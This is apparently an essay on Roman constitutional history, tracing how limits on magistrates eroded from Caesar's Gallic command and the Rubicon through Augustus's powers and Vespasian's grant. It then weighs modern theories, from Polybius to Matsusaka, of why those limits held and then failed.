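No ancient writer gives the date on which Caesar's command in Gaul ended. Two five-year terms beginning in early 59 would have run until early 49. If the second term began when the law of 55 was passed, the command ended in 50. Mommsen (1906), in *Die Rechtsfrage zwischen Caesar und dem Senat*, treated the dispute as a legal question and favoured 1 March 49. *The Terminal Date of Caesar's Gallic Proconsulate* (2010) defends 28 February 49, almost the same date. Other historians have proposed dates in 50, including 1 March, late summer,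 13 November and 29 December, or have denied that the law fixed an exact date. Adcock (2009), in *The Legal Term of Caesar's Governorship in Gaul*, doubts that scholars will ever agree without new evidence.

Cicero's letters from the crisis do not settle whether Caesar's command had ended. Bringmann quotes one from December 50 in which Cicero rehearses what a hostile senator might tell Caesar, that he has held his province for ten years and that the time set by his own whim, if not by the law, has run out. In another letter that month, Cicero admitted that by allowing Caesar to stand in absence, the Romans had in effect allowed him to keep his army too. He disliked both concessions but thought they belonged together.

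### From the vetoes to the Rubicon

In 51 and 50 BC Caesar's enemies repeatedly tried to replace him, but tribunes friendly to him vetoed their proposals. One of these tribunes, Gaius Scribonius Curio, suggested that Caesar and Pompey both give up their armies. Appian reports that in December 50 the senators supported this by 370 votes to 22. The consul Gaius Marcellus dismissed the meeting and, without the senate's authority, asked Pompey to defend Italy.

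On 1 January 49 the senate debated Metellus Scipio's proposal that Caesar dismiss his army by a fixed date or be considered an enemy of the state. *Caesar Offers a Compromise Solution (or So Caesar Says)* (DeLong, 2020) reproduces Caesar's account of the debate from his *Civil War*. Pompey was just outside the city, and Caesar writes that Scipio's speech seemed to come from Pompey's own mouth. Marcus Marcellus wanted to raise an army before the senate decided anything. Marcus Calidius suggested that Pompey go to his provinces, because Caesar feared that Pompey was keeping two legions near Rome to use against him. The senate had recently taken those legions from Caesar for a war in the East that never happened.

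The senators voted for Scipio's proposal, but the tribunes Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius vetoed it. After several days of argument, the senate passed its emergency decree on 7 January, and the two tribunes fled. The decree could not lawfully cancel a veto, so before Caesar had moved a soldier into Italy, his enemies had overridden the officers who were supposed to be able to block the senate.

Caesar was at Ravenna, in his own province, with one legion. He complained to his soldiers about the treatment of the tribunes and said that even Sulla had left the tribunes their veto, which made Sulla sound more lenient than he had been. A few days after the decree, Caesar led the legion across the Rubicon, the small river that marked the border of Italy.

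Even then he and Pompey negotiated. *Caesar Presents His Case to the 13th Legion, Negotiates Unsuccessfully with Pompey* (DeLong, 2020) reproduces another passage, in which Caesar told Pompey's messengers that prestige had always mattered more to him than life, and that his enemies were taking away a privilege the people had granted him. He said he was losing six months of his command, so he evidently counted on keeping it until the summer elections. He offered to disarm if Pompey left for Spain and disarmed too, but neither man trusted the other enough to disarm first. Pompey and the consuls answered that Caesar must first return to Gaul and dismiss his army, and they would not say when Pompey would leave.

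### Rebel or defender of a popular vote?

The traditional reading is that Caesar defied a lawful recall to save himself from prosecution. Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar* describes the tribunes' vetoes as Caesar's excuse for the war and lists other possible motives. Pompey used to say that Caesar wanted general turmoil because he could not afford to finish his building works or give the people what he had led them to expect. Others thought he feared a trial for his conduct as consul in 59, because Cato had often sworn to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his army. After defeating Pompey in 48, Caesar reportedly looked at his dead opponents and said that they had wanted this, and that a court would have condemned him if he had not turned to his soldiers.

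The law also gives this reading some support. The senate normally controlled provincial assignments, and the right to stand for election in absence did not explicitly include a right to keep an army. Sulla's treason law forbade Caesar to lead his army out of his province, regardless of when his command ended.

Morstein-Marx (2021), in *No Return*, thinks fear of prosecution is a poor explanation for Caesar's actions, because it assumes that a trial was certain and its verdict fixed in advance. On his reading, Caesar wanted an honourable return after a great victory, which was well within Republican tradition. His enemies had to abandon basic Republican principles to stop him, and most citizens probably saw him as defending the Republic against a vengeful faction. Neither Caesar nor Pompey seems to have wanted a war, and Morstein-Marx mainly blames Cato's group for it.

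This argument depends on whose view of the Republic counts. In the *Introduction* to the same book, Morstein-Marx objects to treating Cicero and the senate as the judges of what was properly Republican. He counts more than thirty occasions between 140 and 50 BC when the assemblies passed popular laws against a strong consensus in the senate. The people alone could confer honours, and they had set aside the rules before, as when they elected Scipio Aemilianus consul below the legal age. If they had decided that Caesar could stand for election in his absence, the senate had no right to make that decision worthless.

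A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes Morstein-Marx's argument that the emergency decree, not the crossing of the Rubicon, began the military phase of the crisis. He adds that until Pompey sailed from Italy in March, people could not be sure there was a war. The reviewer agrees that hindsight has distorted the story but doubts that a second consulship would have satisfied Caesar, and thinks he would surely have wanted another great command. The reviewer adds that Scipio Africanus had faced hostile senators too and had not started a civil war.

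Morstein-Marx's argument about the election is the more convincing one. The people had voted on exactly this question, and Cicero, who opposed Caesar's plans, admitted in private what the vote implied. Suetonius's stories about a trial are harder to dismiss than Morstein-Marx allows, though a threat from Cato does not prove that a court would have convicted Caesar.

But the right to stand for office did not include a right to invade Italy. Like Sulla in 88, Caesar may have had a good claim to his command, but he had no authority to march. He unilaterally changed the scope of his office by crossing the Rubicon, and because he had an army, nobody outside that office could stop him. His respect for tribunes was also limited. When he reached Rome that spring, the tribune Lucius Metellus tried to keep him out of the treasury, and Caesar threatened to kill him.

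Classics for All notes that Caesar had to show he was not another Sulla, since his generation remembered Sulla's invasion. He pardoned many of his opponents and published no lists of men to kill, but he revived Sulla's office, the dictatorship.

### Dictator four times

Caesar held four dictatorships. The exact dates and terms of the second and third are uncertain, as are the official purposes of all but the first.

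| Appointed | Length | Purpose | Condition for a secure office that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 49 BC | 11 days | To hold elections | He presided over his own election as consul, and so controlled the succession |
| Autumn 48 BC | Probably a year | Unclear, but the civil war was continuing | Nobody outside the office could effectively block him |
| 46 BC | Ten years, as a series of yearly terms | Probably to reorganise the state | He also set the scope of his own work |
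| Early 44 BC | No end | None that limited him | The power no longer had an end, or a successor whom others could obey |

Caesar's first dictatorship would have looked fairly ordinary in the third century BC, except that a praetor appointed him under a special law because both consuls had left with Pompey.

Later, Caesar was often consul and dictator at once while also commanding armies. According to the review of Wilson's *Dictator*, it is sometimes difficult to tell in which capacity he was acting. This made it hard to ask whether he was exceeding the potestas of any one office. Wilson contrasts Sulla, who claimed to be restoring the old Republic, with Caesar, who used the dictatorship to overcome opposition and adapt Rome to its empire.

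Historians disagree about the meaning of the title *dictator perpetuo*, which Caesar took by mid-February 44. Wilson takes *perpetuus* to mean "uninterrupted", so that Caesar would keep his powers for as long as he saw fit and might eventually have resigned in favour of an heir. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Morstein-Marx translates the title as "Continuous Dictator" but accepts that "dictator for life" was a reasonable Greek version. The difference matters much more for judging Caesar's ambitions than for judging the office. If only the holder can decide when his power ends, no one else can enforce a limit on it, and if he can also hand it to an heir, he controls the succession as well.

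Other offices became favours that Caesar could distribute. He raised the number of praetors to sixteen, about what the Romans had needed for decades, but the voters had less say in who filled the posts. When a consul died on the last day of 45, Caesar had Gaius Caninius Rebilus elected for the few hours that remained. Cicero joked that Caninius was so vigilant that he never slept during his consulship. Caesar also arranged some magistracies years in advance before a planned war against Parthia.

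### Two tribunes and a ban

Early in 44 BC somebody put a diadem, a royal headband, on a statue of Caesar. The tribunes Gaius Epidius Marullus and Lucius Caesetius Flavus had it removed. When people in a crowd greeted Caesar as king, the tribunes arrested the man who had started it. Caesar said they were robbing him of the credit for refusing the title. The tribunes complained publicly that they could no longer speak freely.

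Caesar then had another tribune, Helvius Cinna, propose a law to remove Marullus and Flavus from office, and he expelled them from the senate. The procedure resembled the vote against Octavius in 133, but Marullus and Flavus had not vetoed anything the people wanted. Caesar had gone to war claiming to defend the tribunes, and now the last officers who could lawfully have blocked him stayed in office only if he allowed it. At the next consular elections, some citizens voted for the two dismissed tribunes.

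About 60 senators joined the plot that killed Caesar on 15 March. Mark Antony, now consul and previously Caesar's deputy as master of the horse, soon abolished the dictatorship by law. Anyone who proposed the office, voted for it or accepted it could be put to death. The review of *Dictator* suggests that Antony wanted to distance himself from the title. The law did not forbid similar powers under another name, and in November 43 Antony, Octavian and the younger Lepidus took them for five years as a board of three.

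## Augustus and powers held without the offices

Historians call the board of three the triumvirate. An assembly created it on 27 November 43 BC, and its full title, three men for setting the state in order, named the same task Sulla had been given as dictator. Its youngest member was Octavian, the future Augustus. His *Res Gestae*, the official account of his achievements, opens with the boast that at nineteen he raised an army on his own initiative and at his own expense. Before the triumvirate was created, the senate had given him imperium to fight Antony. When both consuls died in that war, he had marched on Rome, become consul himself and made peace with Antony.

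A tribune, Publius Titius, carried the law. According to an online entry on his career, *Publius Titius*, he had already carried a bill that August to expel his colleague Servilius Casca, one of Caesar's assassins. Ninety years after the vote against Octavius, expulsion was becoming a normal way to deal with an uncooperative tribune.

No copy of the law survives. *Triumvirs*, an online history of the period, suggests that the law simply empowered the three men to do whatever was needed to set the state in order. They could kill citizens without trial, and the tribunes could not intervene. They appointed the governors and decided years in advance who would hold the magistracies, although the senate still met.

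The triumvirate kept two of the old limits, equal members and a five-year term, but neither worked. Each of the three had his own provinces and legions, so a serious disagreement meant war. Octavian forced Lepidus out in 36 BC, leaving Antony as his only colleague. According to *PACTS to rule ROME*, a chronology from California State University, Northridge, the first term also expired before anyone renewed it. The three stayed in power anyway, then took another five years, to the end of 33 BC.

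Historians disagree about Octavian's legal position after that. Vervaet, building on a theory of Ugo Coli, argues that this kind of office ended only when its holder abdicated, so Octavian remained a triumvir until 27 BC. Frolov (2024), in *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae*, objects that a deadline would then have meant nothing. Vervaet also has to suppose that Octavian kept quiet about the office for years and then resigned it publicly.

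Frolov thinks that Octavian and Antony became promagistrates, who kept their imperium outside Rome until successors arrived. This explanation is simpler, and it fits earlier practice, in which generals kept their imperium until they crossed the pomerium. But nobody could send a successor to either man. Frolov suggests that contemporaries saw the triumvirate as a temporary legal form for a personal power that would outlast it.

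### An oath to one man

In 32 BC, as war with Antony approached, Octavian found another basis for his position in an oath of allegiance. The *Res Gestae* reports that all of Italy swore it voluntarily and demanded him as its leader. The provinces of Gaul, Spain, Africa, Sicily and Sardinia took the same oath.

Roman soldiers had always sworn to obey their commander, as Cinna's did in 87 BC once they had decided that he was still consul. The people of Italy who swore to Octavian were mostly civilians, and he does not mention any office that entitled him to their oath. As he describes it, they swore to him personally, with no stated end to the obligation and no successor who would inherit it.

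He is also our main witness that they did so voluntarily. A small town would have needed courage to refuse him.

Some people wanted to go further. Cassius Dio writes that in 27 BC Sextus Pacuvius dedicated himself to Augustus in the senate "after the fashion of the Spaniards" and advised everyone else to do the same. Augustus tried to stop him.

### The settlement of 27 BC

Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC and took over his armies. He was consul every year from then on. The *Res Gestae* states that he had "absolute control of affairs" by universal consent, and that in 28 and 27 he transferred the state to the senate and people. In thanks, the senate gave him the name Augustus.

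According to Cassius Dio, Augustus returned the peaceful provinces, such as Asia, Africa and Greece, to the senate and kept the dangerous ones, including Gaul, Syria, Egypt and most of Spain. He said he was sparing the senators hardship and danger, but Dio thinks his real aim was to be the only man with soldiers. Dio exaggerates slightly, since the senate's governor of Macedonia also had troops for some years, but Augustus did command most of the legions.

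Pompey had governed Spain through deputies, and Augustus did the same with a much larger provincia. According to Cassius Dio, Augustus's deputies wore swords and served for as long as he liked, while the senate's governors drew lots for their provinces, wore civilian dress and left after a year. This arrangement removed the pressure that had once kept commands short. A senator who wanted an army in Gaul no longer gained anything by complaining that its commander had been there too long, because that commander was Augustus, and only Augustus could appoint him.

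Cassius Dio also lists rules for all the governors. They could not raise troops or collect extra money without an order from the senate or the emperor, and when a successor arrived they had to leave at once and be home within three months. These were rather strict versions of the Republic's old restrictions, and Augustus enforced them on everyone except himself.

Augustus accepted his provinces for only ten years and promised to return them sooner if he pacified them sooner. Cassius Dio records renewals of five years, five more, and then ten years three times, for a total of fifty years including the original ten. Augustus died in AD 14, with most of the last ten years remaining.

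Each renewal of Augustus's powers needed a vote, so in principle the senate could have refused. But he was much harder to replace than a general in 180 BC, when the senate could refuse to extend a command and send someone else. By 17 BC Augustus had chosen nearly all the generals. Later emperors received their powers for life but still held a celebration every ten years, as if to mark a renewal.

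### The settlement of 23 BC

Augustus held one of the two consulships every year, which blocked the careers of other senators. Devereaux, in *The Afterlife of the Roman Republic*, identifies this as a major source of discontent. In 23 BC, after recovering from an illness, he resigned the consulship. Cassius Dio reports that he did so outside the city, on the Alban Mount, so that nobody could prevent him. He chose as his replacement Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Caesar's assassin Brutus and still kept portraits of him.

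The senate then voted Augustus powers that no longer depended on his being consul. The table lists them alongside the command he already had.

| What Augustus held | Office it came from | Limit that was now missing |
|---|---|---|
| Command of most of the army, through deputies | Proconsul | A single task or region, with rivals waiting to take over |
| Imperium that he kept when he entered Rome | Proconsul | Loss of command at the pomerium |
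| Authority above that of other governors | Proconsul | Confinement to his own provincia |
| The tribunes' veto and inviolability, for life | Tribune of the plebs | Yearly election, and the lack of any army |
| The right to put a matter to every meeting of the senate | Consul | The one-year term, and a colleague with the same power |

As a patrician, Augustus could not be a tribune. Cassius Dio notes that the emperors took the tribunes' full power without the title, and counted the years of their reigns by that power.

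The combination of Augustus's powers mattered more than any single one. He held both the veto and the command of soldiers, which had belonged to different men under the Republic.

The ten real tribunes remained and could still obstruct the senate, but Devereaux comments that only an idiot would have tried to block the emperor. By 12 BC very few men were standing for the tribunate because, according to Cassius Dio, the office had lost its power. Augustus had to make the serving magistrates nominate candidates.

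It is less clear how long Augustus's imperium was supposed to last. Cassius Dio writes that he became proconsul "once and for all and for life", but also lists the renewals. Brunt (1977), in *Lex de Imperio Vespasiani*, thinks historians have often misread the first passage as a grant of lifelong imperium. One possible explanation is that Augustus no longer lost his imperium when he entered Rome, while his assignment to particular provinces still had an end date. Generals awaiting a triumph had been in a similar position.

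### Could Augustus give orders to other governors?

Historians usually call Augustus's authority over other governors *imperium maius*, "greater imperium". According to a review of Drogula's *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire*, this was never a separate type of power, because Romans used the phrase only to compare one man's imperium with another's. Drogula believes that the Romans developed the idea in the 50s BC and granted such authority to Brutus and Cassius in 43. The reviewer finds no decisive evidence for the grant and points out that Cicero's proposal to give it to Cassius failed. If neither man received it, Augustus may have been the first to do so.

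The best evidence that Augustus used this power comes from Cyrene, in North Africa, which was one of the senate's provinces. *Cyrene Edicts of Augustus* describes a marble slab, about two metres high, that preserves orders he issued there in 7 and 6 BC, including new rules for choosing courts and juries. According to *Imperivm Maivs*, many scholars took its publication as final proof that Cassius Dio was right. The slab proves that Augustus gave instructions in another governor's province and that people there took them seriously, but we cannot learn the wording of the vote in 23 BC from it.

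Sawiński quotes the surviving text of a funeral speech for Marcus Agrippa, Augustus's chief general and son-in-law. The speech mentions a law under which nobody was to have greater imperium than Agrippa in any province where the state needed him. The law made him at least the equal of the local governor, but not necessarily his superior.

Fergus Millar questioned whether the two groups of provinces were ever really separate. He argued that they differed in how their governors were chosen, what insignia they carried and how long they served, but that the division of 27 BC did not divide authority. Cotton accepts this argument in *Cassius Dio, Mommsen and the quinquefascales*.

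The Romans seem to have been unsure how far Augustus's powers extended. Cassius Dio describes the trial of Marcus Primus, a governor of Macedonia who had made war on the Odrysae, a Thracian people, apparently without permission. Primus claimed first that Augustus had approved the war and then that Marcellus, presumably Augustus's young nephew, had done so. Augustus came to court without a summons and denied giving any such instruction. When Primus's advocate, Licinius Murena, asked who had called him there, Augustus answered that the public interest had.

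Quite a few jurors voted to acquit Primus all the same. The old ban on unauthorised wars was still in force, and a jury could still displease Augustus. But Primus hoped to excuse himself by naming a member of Augustus's family, which would have been a very strange defence in 171 BC. Soon afterwards Murena was accused of joining a plot against Augustus and died without standing trial. Dio did not know whether the accusation was true.

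### Why he refused to be dictator

In 22 BC the Tiber flooded, disease spread through Italy and food ran short. Many Romans decided this had happened because Augustus was no longer consul. Cassius Dio writes that a crowd shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. The people then brought Augustus a dictator's twenty-four bundles of rods. He begged them to stop, and when they would not, he tore his clothes.

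Augustus agreed only to take charge of the grain supply, as Pompey had once done. The *Res Gestae* claims that he ended the danger within a few days at his own expense. It says he also refused a consulship that he could have held every year or for life.

According to Cassius Dio, Augustus refused the dictatorship because he already had more power than a dictator, and the title would only have brought him jealousy and hatred. This is convincing, given Caesar's murder and Antony's law against the office. A traditional dictator would also have had to resign once the food shortage ended, whereas Augustus could use the grain commission to end it and keep his other powers.

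Burden-Strevens argues in *The Republican Dictatorship* that Dio, a monarchist, thought the Republic could survive only while it could fall back on a legitimate form of temporary monarchy, the dictatorship.

The voters held a consulship open for Augustus in 21 BC and again in 19, and rioted over who should fill it when he declined. In 19 he ended the trouble by appointing a consul himself. Dio claims that he then accepted a consul's authority for life, with twelve lictors and a seat between the two consuls. Brunt thinks Augustus may have gained only the right to display in Rome and Italy the insignia of a power he already had, but finds it inconceivable that he had the insignia without the power.

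Dio also claims that Augustus became supervisor of morals for five years, but Augustus denies this in the *Res Gestae*. He writes that the senate and people offered him the post three times, without a colleague, and that he refused it, as he did any power contrary to ancestral tradition. He says he instead used his tribunician power to carry out what the senate wanted. Brunt does not accept Dio's version as it stands, though it may be based on some authorisation.

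### "Of power I possessed no more"

In chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, Augustus writes that after 27 BC he exceeded everyone in *auctoritas*, meaning personal authority or rank, but had no more *potestas* "than those who were my colleagues in any magistracy".

Augustus claimed in the *Res Gestae* that he had no more power than his colleagues in each magistracy. This is nearly true, because the claim covers only magistracies. When Augustus was consul, the other consul had the same legal power. But most of his power after 23 BC did not come from a magistracy. No colleague shared his command over the provinces, and he had a colleague in the tribunician power only when he asked the senate for one, which he did five times.

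Many historians have treated the sentence as Augustus's own theory of how he ruled. Rowe (2013), in *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus*, doubts this because no other source repeats the idea. He thinks the sentence probably refers to a single event, when Octavian became first speaker of the senate in 28 BC. One difficulty with this reading is that the sentence begins "after that time" and follows the honours of 27 BC in the chapter. But Rowe is right that historians have based a great deal of theory on one sentence.

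In the *Res Gestae*, Augustus records spending 860 million sesterces on land for veterans, 400 million on cash payments to them, and 170 million on a new military treasury to reward long service, a total of about 1,430 million for soldiers. He also gave the ordinary treasury 150 million when it ran short. Because he was subsidising the treasury, the senate could hardly restrain him by withholding money.

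Cassius Dio thought that Augustus's control of money and soldiers made him an absolute ruler regardless of the regulations, and that he spent public funds as he pleased. Devereaux adds that Augustus needed the senators. Almost no one else in Rome had experience running provinces and armies, and he could not pay his soldiers without the revenue the senators collected.

### How much of the Republic was left?

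Cassius Dio was certain that the result was a monarchy. He thought the emperors collected republican powers and titles to make it seem that they held only what the Romans had granted them. Cooley, in *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, warns that Dio saw Augustus too much from a third-century perspective and wanted to portray him as a model ruler. Devereaux, who does not rely on Dio alone, calls Augustus's claim to have restored the Republic essentially a lie, but suspects that Augustus believed it.

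The magistracies still mattered under Augustus. Praetors ran the courts, and ex-consuls and ex-praetors governed the richest provinces. Italy and the senate's provinces may together have held about half of the empire's population. People rioted over the consulship in 21 BC, so they cannot have thought it was worthless.

But the voters were losing their part in elections. In AD 5 a law let special groups of senators and wealthy jurors vote first, which nearly guaranteed victory for the candidates they preferred. In AD 14, when Tiberius succeeded Augustus, the senate took over elections and the assemblies only confirmed its choices.

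Augustus is hard to fit into the definition of capture used for earlier magistrates. He did not stay on as consul after his term or ignore a tribune's veto. The Romans voted him each power, usually with enthusiasm, and the offices kept their old rules, which did not bind him because he did not hold the offices. But his position as a whole fails the fourth condition badly, because nobody outside it could block or punish him.

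### The powers pass to Vespasian

Augustus's position was built around him personally and could have ended when he died, so he shared his powers with possible successors. Agrippa received tribunician power for five years in 18 BC and for another five in 13 BC, but he died before Augustus. Tiberius already held tribunician power and imperium when Augustus died.

Later emperors could receive Augustus's powers all at once. Cassius Dio, in a passage Brunt quotes, says that Gaius (Caligula) took in a single day in AD 37 all the powers that Augustus had accepted slowly and one at a time. When Gaius was murdered in 41, the consuls ordered his uncle Claudius to submit to the senate, the people and the laws. After their soldiers deserted them, Dio reports, they voted Claudius the powers too.

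Part of a later grant survives on a bronze tablet. Vespasian, a general with no family connection to Augustus, won a civil war in AD 69, and the Romans voted him his powers that December or early in 70. Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne (1961), in *Law on Vespasian's Imperium*, translate what remains. Vespasian could make treaties with whomever he wished and summon the senate. Candidates he recommended received special consideration at elections. He could extend the pomerium, as Claudius had. (Cola di Rienzo, who rediscovered the tablet in the fourteenth century, confused the pomerium with a *pomarium*, an orchard.)

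Two clauses went much further, allowing Vespasian to do whatever he considered in the public interest and exempting him from any law that had not bound Augustus, Tiberius or Claudius. The list leaves out Gaius and Nero, whom the Romans preferred not to cite as precedents. Another clause made everything Vespasian had already done as valid as if the people had ordered it, much as an earlier vote had done for Sulla.

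Johnson and colleagues leave open whether the tablet records a special law for Vespasian or a standard grant. Its beginning is missing, so we cannot tell whether the law conferred the tribunician power or imperium. Brunt argues that nearly all of it was copied from earlier grants, probably going back to AD 37, with additions made for Claudius and later emperors. The repeated phrase "just as it was lawful for" Augustus and the others supports this. Brunt also sees the tablet as the basis for the later legal doctrines that an emperor could make law and did not have to obey it.

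By AD 70 there was something like an office of emperor. It had a recognised set of powers, which were conferred by a vote, and a man from outside Augustus's family could receive them because earlier emperors had. Soldiers and governors could obey whoever held the position. But the surviving clauses set no term, give nobody a veto, and include no procedure for choosing the next emperor, which the armies had settled by fighting in 69.

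## Why the limits held for centuries and then failed

The Romans never voted to abolish the Republic. *The Roman Republic and the Crisis of American Democracy* (2020) examines why the system collapsed although nothing suggests that anyone ever intended to overthrow it. It attributes the collapse to changes in Roman norms and to people's loss of confidence that their institutions could carry the community into the future.

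The offices of 133 BC were much the same as those of 200 BC. A theory of why magistrates obeyed the rules in 200 BC should therefore also identify something that later weakened. Several of the best-known theories explain the obedience much better than its later breakdown, or the reverse.

### Polybius and the balance of powers

In *The Histories* (translated 1923), Polybius set out to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years. He thought the form of a state's constitution was the main cause of its success or failure. Each simple form had a built-in fault, just as iron is prone to rust. Kingship decayed into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule, until the people found a master again and the cycle restarted. Rome had delayed this decay by combining all three forms. The consuls looked like kings, the senate like an aristocracy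 and the assemblies like a democracy.

In Polybius's account, the consuls, the senate and the people restrained each other because none could get much done alone. A consul in the field had almost unlimited authority, but his legions received no grain, clothing or pay without the senate's consent. The people ratified or rejected his treaties, and he had to account to them for his actions when he left office. The senate needed the people to confirm its most serious criminal inquiries, and a single tribune could stop it from meeting. Ordinary citizens were wary of the senate because it controlled the public contracts in which many of them had money, for everything from harbours to mines, and because it supplied the judges for large lawsuits.

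The consuls of Polybius's time usually went where the senate sent them. But the historian Frank Walbank warns that Polybius sometimes simplified his material to fit an overly neat pattern. For example, Polybius writes that a consul on campaign could spend as much public money as he liked, but soon afterwards he writes that the senate could ruin the campaign by withholding supplies. Both statements can be true only if the consul was spending money the senate had already released.

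Polybius's own comparison with other states further weakens his theory. He says that Carthage had kings, a council of elders and a people with powers of their own, much like Rome and Sparta. If all three states had mixed constitutions, the mixture cannot explain why Rome did better than the other two. Polybius therefore adds other causes, which are sensible but have little to do with the balance of powers. Carthage was past its prime and relied on foreign mercenaries, while Rome's soldiers were citizens. Sparta's iron money could not pay for wars abroad.

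Polybius also predicted that Rome would decline. Once a state had no serious rivals, he thought, its citizens would live more extravagantly and compete too fiercely for office. Politicians would flatter the people, who would then refuse to obey their leaders. His prediction fits the late Republic well, perhaps because he had seen some of it. According to *Polybius on the Roman Constitution*, the scholar Cuntz proposed in 1902 that, after the events of 133 BC, Polybius added a few passages about the coming decline.

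The theory of mutual dependence suggests one good reason why the limits failed. Under the theory, they held only while generals needed the senate's money, and by 83 BC Sulla no longer needed it.

### Self-restraint and a warning to Lepidus

Brennan puts more weight on how magistrates behaved. Until the late 50s BC, most magistrates in the city used much less than their full power because they valued harmony within the governing class. The rarity of vetoes between colleagues supports this view.

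Cicero's *Philippic 13* (translated 1926) states the principle behind this restraint. In the spring of 43 BC the younger Lepidus, who governed two provinces with armies, was urging the senate to make peace with Mark Antony. Cicero said that Lepidus's army belonged to the whole state. He imagined someone objecting that Lepidus could use it as his own, and answered that what a man can do "is not necessarily lawful", even if no rule forbids it. He added that Lepidus would obey if the senate and people moved him to another task.

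Cicero urged Lepidus to live up to his great-grandfather, the censor of 179 BC. This was an odd choice of model, since Brennan describes how the elder Lepidus, as head of the state priesthood, whipped a Vestal virgin for letting the sacred fire go out but excused the chief Vestal, his own daughter, for the same offence. Cicero was also inconsistent about private armies. He feared Lepidus and demanded restraint from him, but he needed the young Octavian and praised him in the same speech, even though Octavian had raised troops without holding any office. Before the end of the year, Lepidus and Octavian had joined Antony in the triumvirate.

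Self-restraint also needs explaining, since it describes what magistrates did but not why they stopped. Part of the explanation is that a consul in the city would soon sit in the senate among the men he had offended. A governor abroad had less to fear, and the Romans increasingly replaced custom with statute to control him. Caesar's extortion law of 59 BC even limited how many friends a governor could take with him, and it was so thorough that it was still in force in the sixth century AD. The legislators who wrote such detailed rules had presumably stopped trusting governors to restrain themselves. Yet as Brennan notes, the Romans who passed so many of these laws also accepted enormous special commands.

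### Nobles who wanted their turn

Other historians, notably Karl-Joachim Hölkeskamp, emphasise competition among the nobles, who fought hard for offices that only the voters could give them but accepted common rules for the contest. A noble who hoped to be consul next year had a personal reason to make sure that this year's consul left on time.

Roman funerals displayed the honor that came with high office. Polybius writes that when a distinguished man died, people who resembled his ancestors wore the ancestors' masks and the robes of the highest office each had held. They rode in chariots behind the fasces and sat on ivory chairs in the Forum while a son or other relative recounted what each ancestor had achieved. Polybius could not imagine a more inspiring sight for an ambitious young man. The effect of the display depended on other families continuing to respect the offices.

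Competition also stayed fairly open. Matsusaka cites a study by Keith Hopkins and Graham Burton of the 364 consuls between 249 and 50 BC. About 35% of them, more than 120 men, had no consul among their ancestors in the previous three generations. Voters could also be unpredictable. Lucius Hostilius Mancinus nearly lost his force at the siege of Carthage, and his commander sent him home. He set up a painting of the siege in the Forum, charmed passers-by with his explanations of it, and became consul for 145 BC. Quintus Metellus, who had just conquered Macedonia but had a reputation for harshness, lost that election and the next one.

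This is the best explanation of why the limits held, because it gives people a selfish reason to enforce them. Brennan's evidence on yearly succession in the provinces supports it directly. But the same ambition drove Marius, Pompey and Caesar. Rivals can restrain a man only while they have some chance of replacing him, and nobody in the 50s BC could match Pompey's victories or Caesar's army. The loser must also be able to accept defeat and try again. Sulla's reforms had made defeat more likely, and by 49 BC Caesar and his enemies each thought they would be ruined if the other side got its way.

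### A constitution above ordinary law

Straumann argues in *Crisis and Constitutionalism* that the late Republic produced the first constitutional theory in the modern sense, one based on higher norms that protect certain interests of the individual. He holds that the Romans had long assumed such norms without spelling them out, and that the growing use of emergency measures and extraordinary powers provoked Cicero and some of his contemporaries to argue for these norms openly.

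Cicero appealed to a standard above statute when he condemned the law that let a dictator kill citizens without trial. He also assumed such a standard in his warning to Lepidus.

However, Roman institutions gave this standard very little protection, because no court could overrule an assembly. Matsusaka reports that the historian Andrew Lintott suggests the assemblies could even have abolished the Republic, and adds that they arguably did so in 23 BC. Straumann's timing also makes it hard to use this standard to explain the earlier success. The explicit theory came out of the crisis, so it cannot have prevented trouble in the third century BC, and the unspoken version is hard to tell apart from custom.

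Its influence on later governments is clearer. According to OUPblog, the American founders drew on a tradition, derived from Cicero, of trusting constitutional rules more than virtue to keep a republic from decaying.

### Do formal institutions explain Roman politics at all?

Lintott published *The Constitution of the Roman Republic* in 1999, and Mouritsen's review called it "an unashamedly old-fashioned book". Mouritsen thought it artificial to analyse magistrates separately from the senate because magistrates and senators belonged to the same social class. Many historians had shared this view since 1912, when Matthias Gelzer argued that power in Rome lay mainly in friendships between nobles and in the obligations of their poorer dependants.

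Sandberg (2005), in *Re-constructing the Political System of Republican Rome*, defends Lintott. He says nobody would ignore the difference between the United States Congress and the Supreme Court in the nineteenth century just because their members came from similar backgrounds. He adds that Romans were unusually strict about form. A priest who slipped in a set prayer had to repeat the whole rite, and election winners had to resign if augurs found a fault in the election, as both consuls did in 162 BC. Roman scholars also wrote books about the powers of the magistrates.

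The resignations of 162 BC are very hard to explain if only social ties mattered, since the two men gave up the most desirable office in Rome over a matter of procedure. The office a man acted in could also decide the result. In 133 BC many rich landholders opposed Tiberius Gracchus, but they needed a tribune to stop him. Mouritsen's approach better explains whether an officer would dare to use his power. In 67 BC, for example, seven tribunes stayed silent although their legal right to veto had not changed.

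Sandberg also warns that historians know less about the institutions than their reference books suggest. Giovanni Rotondi's standard list, also from 1912, contains more than 700 named Roman laws and bills, but the *Digest*, the major collection of Roman legal writing, mentions only about 35 by name. Modern scholars reconstructed many of the other names and sometimes guessed the proposer. Sandberg finds that much of the civil legislation they attribute to consuls before Sulla is uncertain or conjectural, and that ancient writers usually present tribunes as the lawmakers. Any theory that the consuls were powerful legislators in this period therefore needs careful checking.

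### Was it a long-lived democracy?

Matsusaka scores the Republic's institutions on two modern democracy indexes. On Polity5, which runs from −10 to 10, he gives the middle Republic a 9 and classical Athens a 10. The United States scored 8 in 2018. On the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, he gives Rome 6.80 out of 10 and Athens 7.39, which makes both "flawed democracies". He dates the Republic from 509 to 49 BC, or 460 years, compared with 186 years for Athens.

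He also suggests how Roman procedure may have made politics more stable. Officials posted a bill weeks before the vote, and citizens could not amend it at the meeting, whereas Athenians could propose changes from the floor. A well-known result in voting theory is that if a majority can amend a policy on several issues at once, there is usually some amendment that another majority prefers, so no policy is safe for long. Letting the presiding magistrate control the agenda prevents this endless revision. Group voting also stopped the city's inhabitants from dominating, because they belonged to only four of the 35 tribes.

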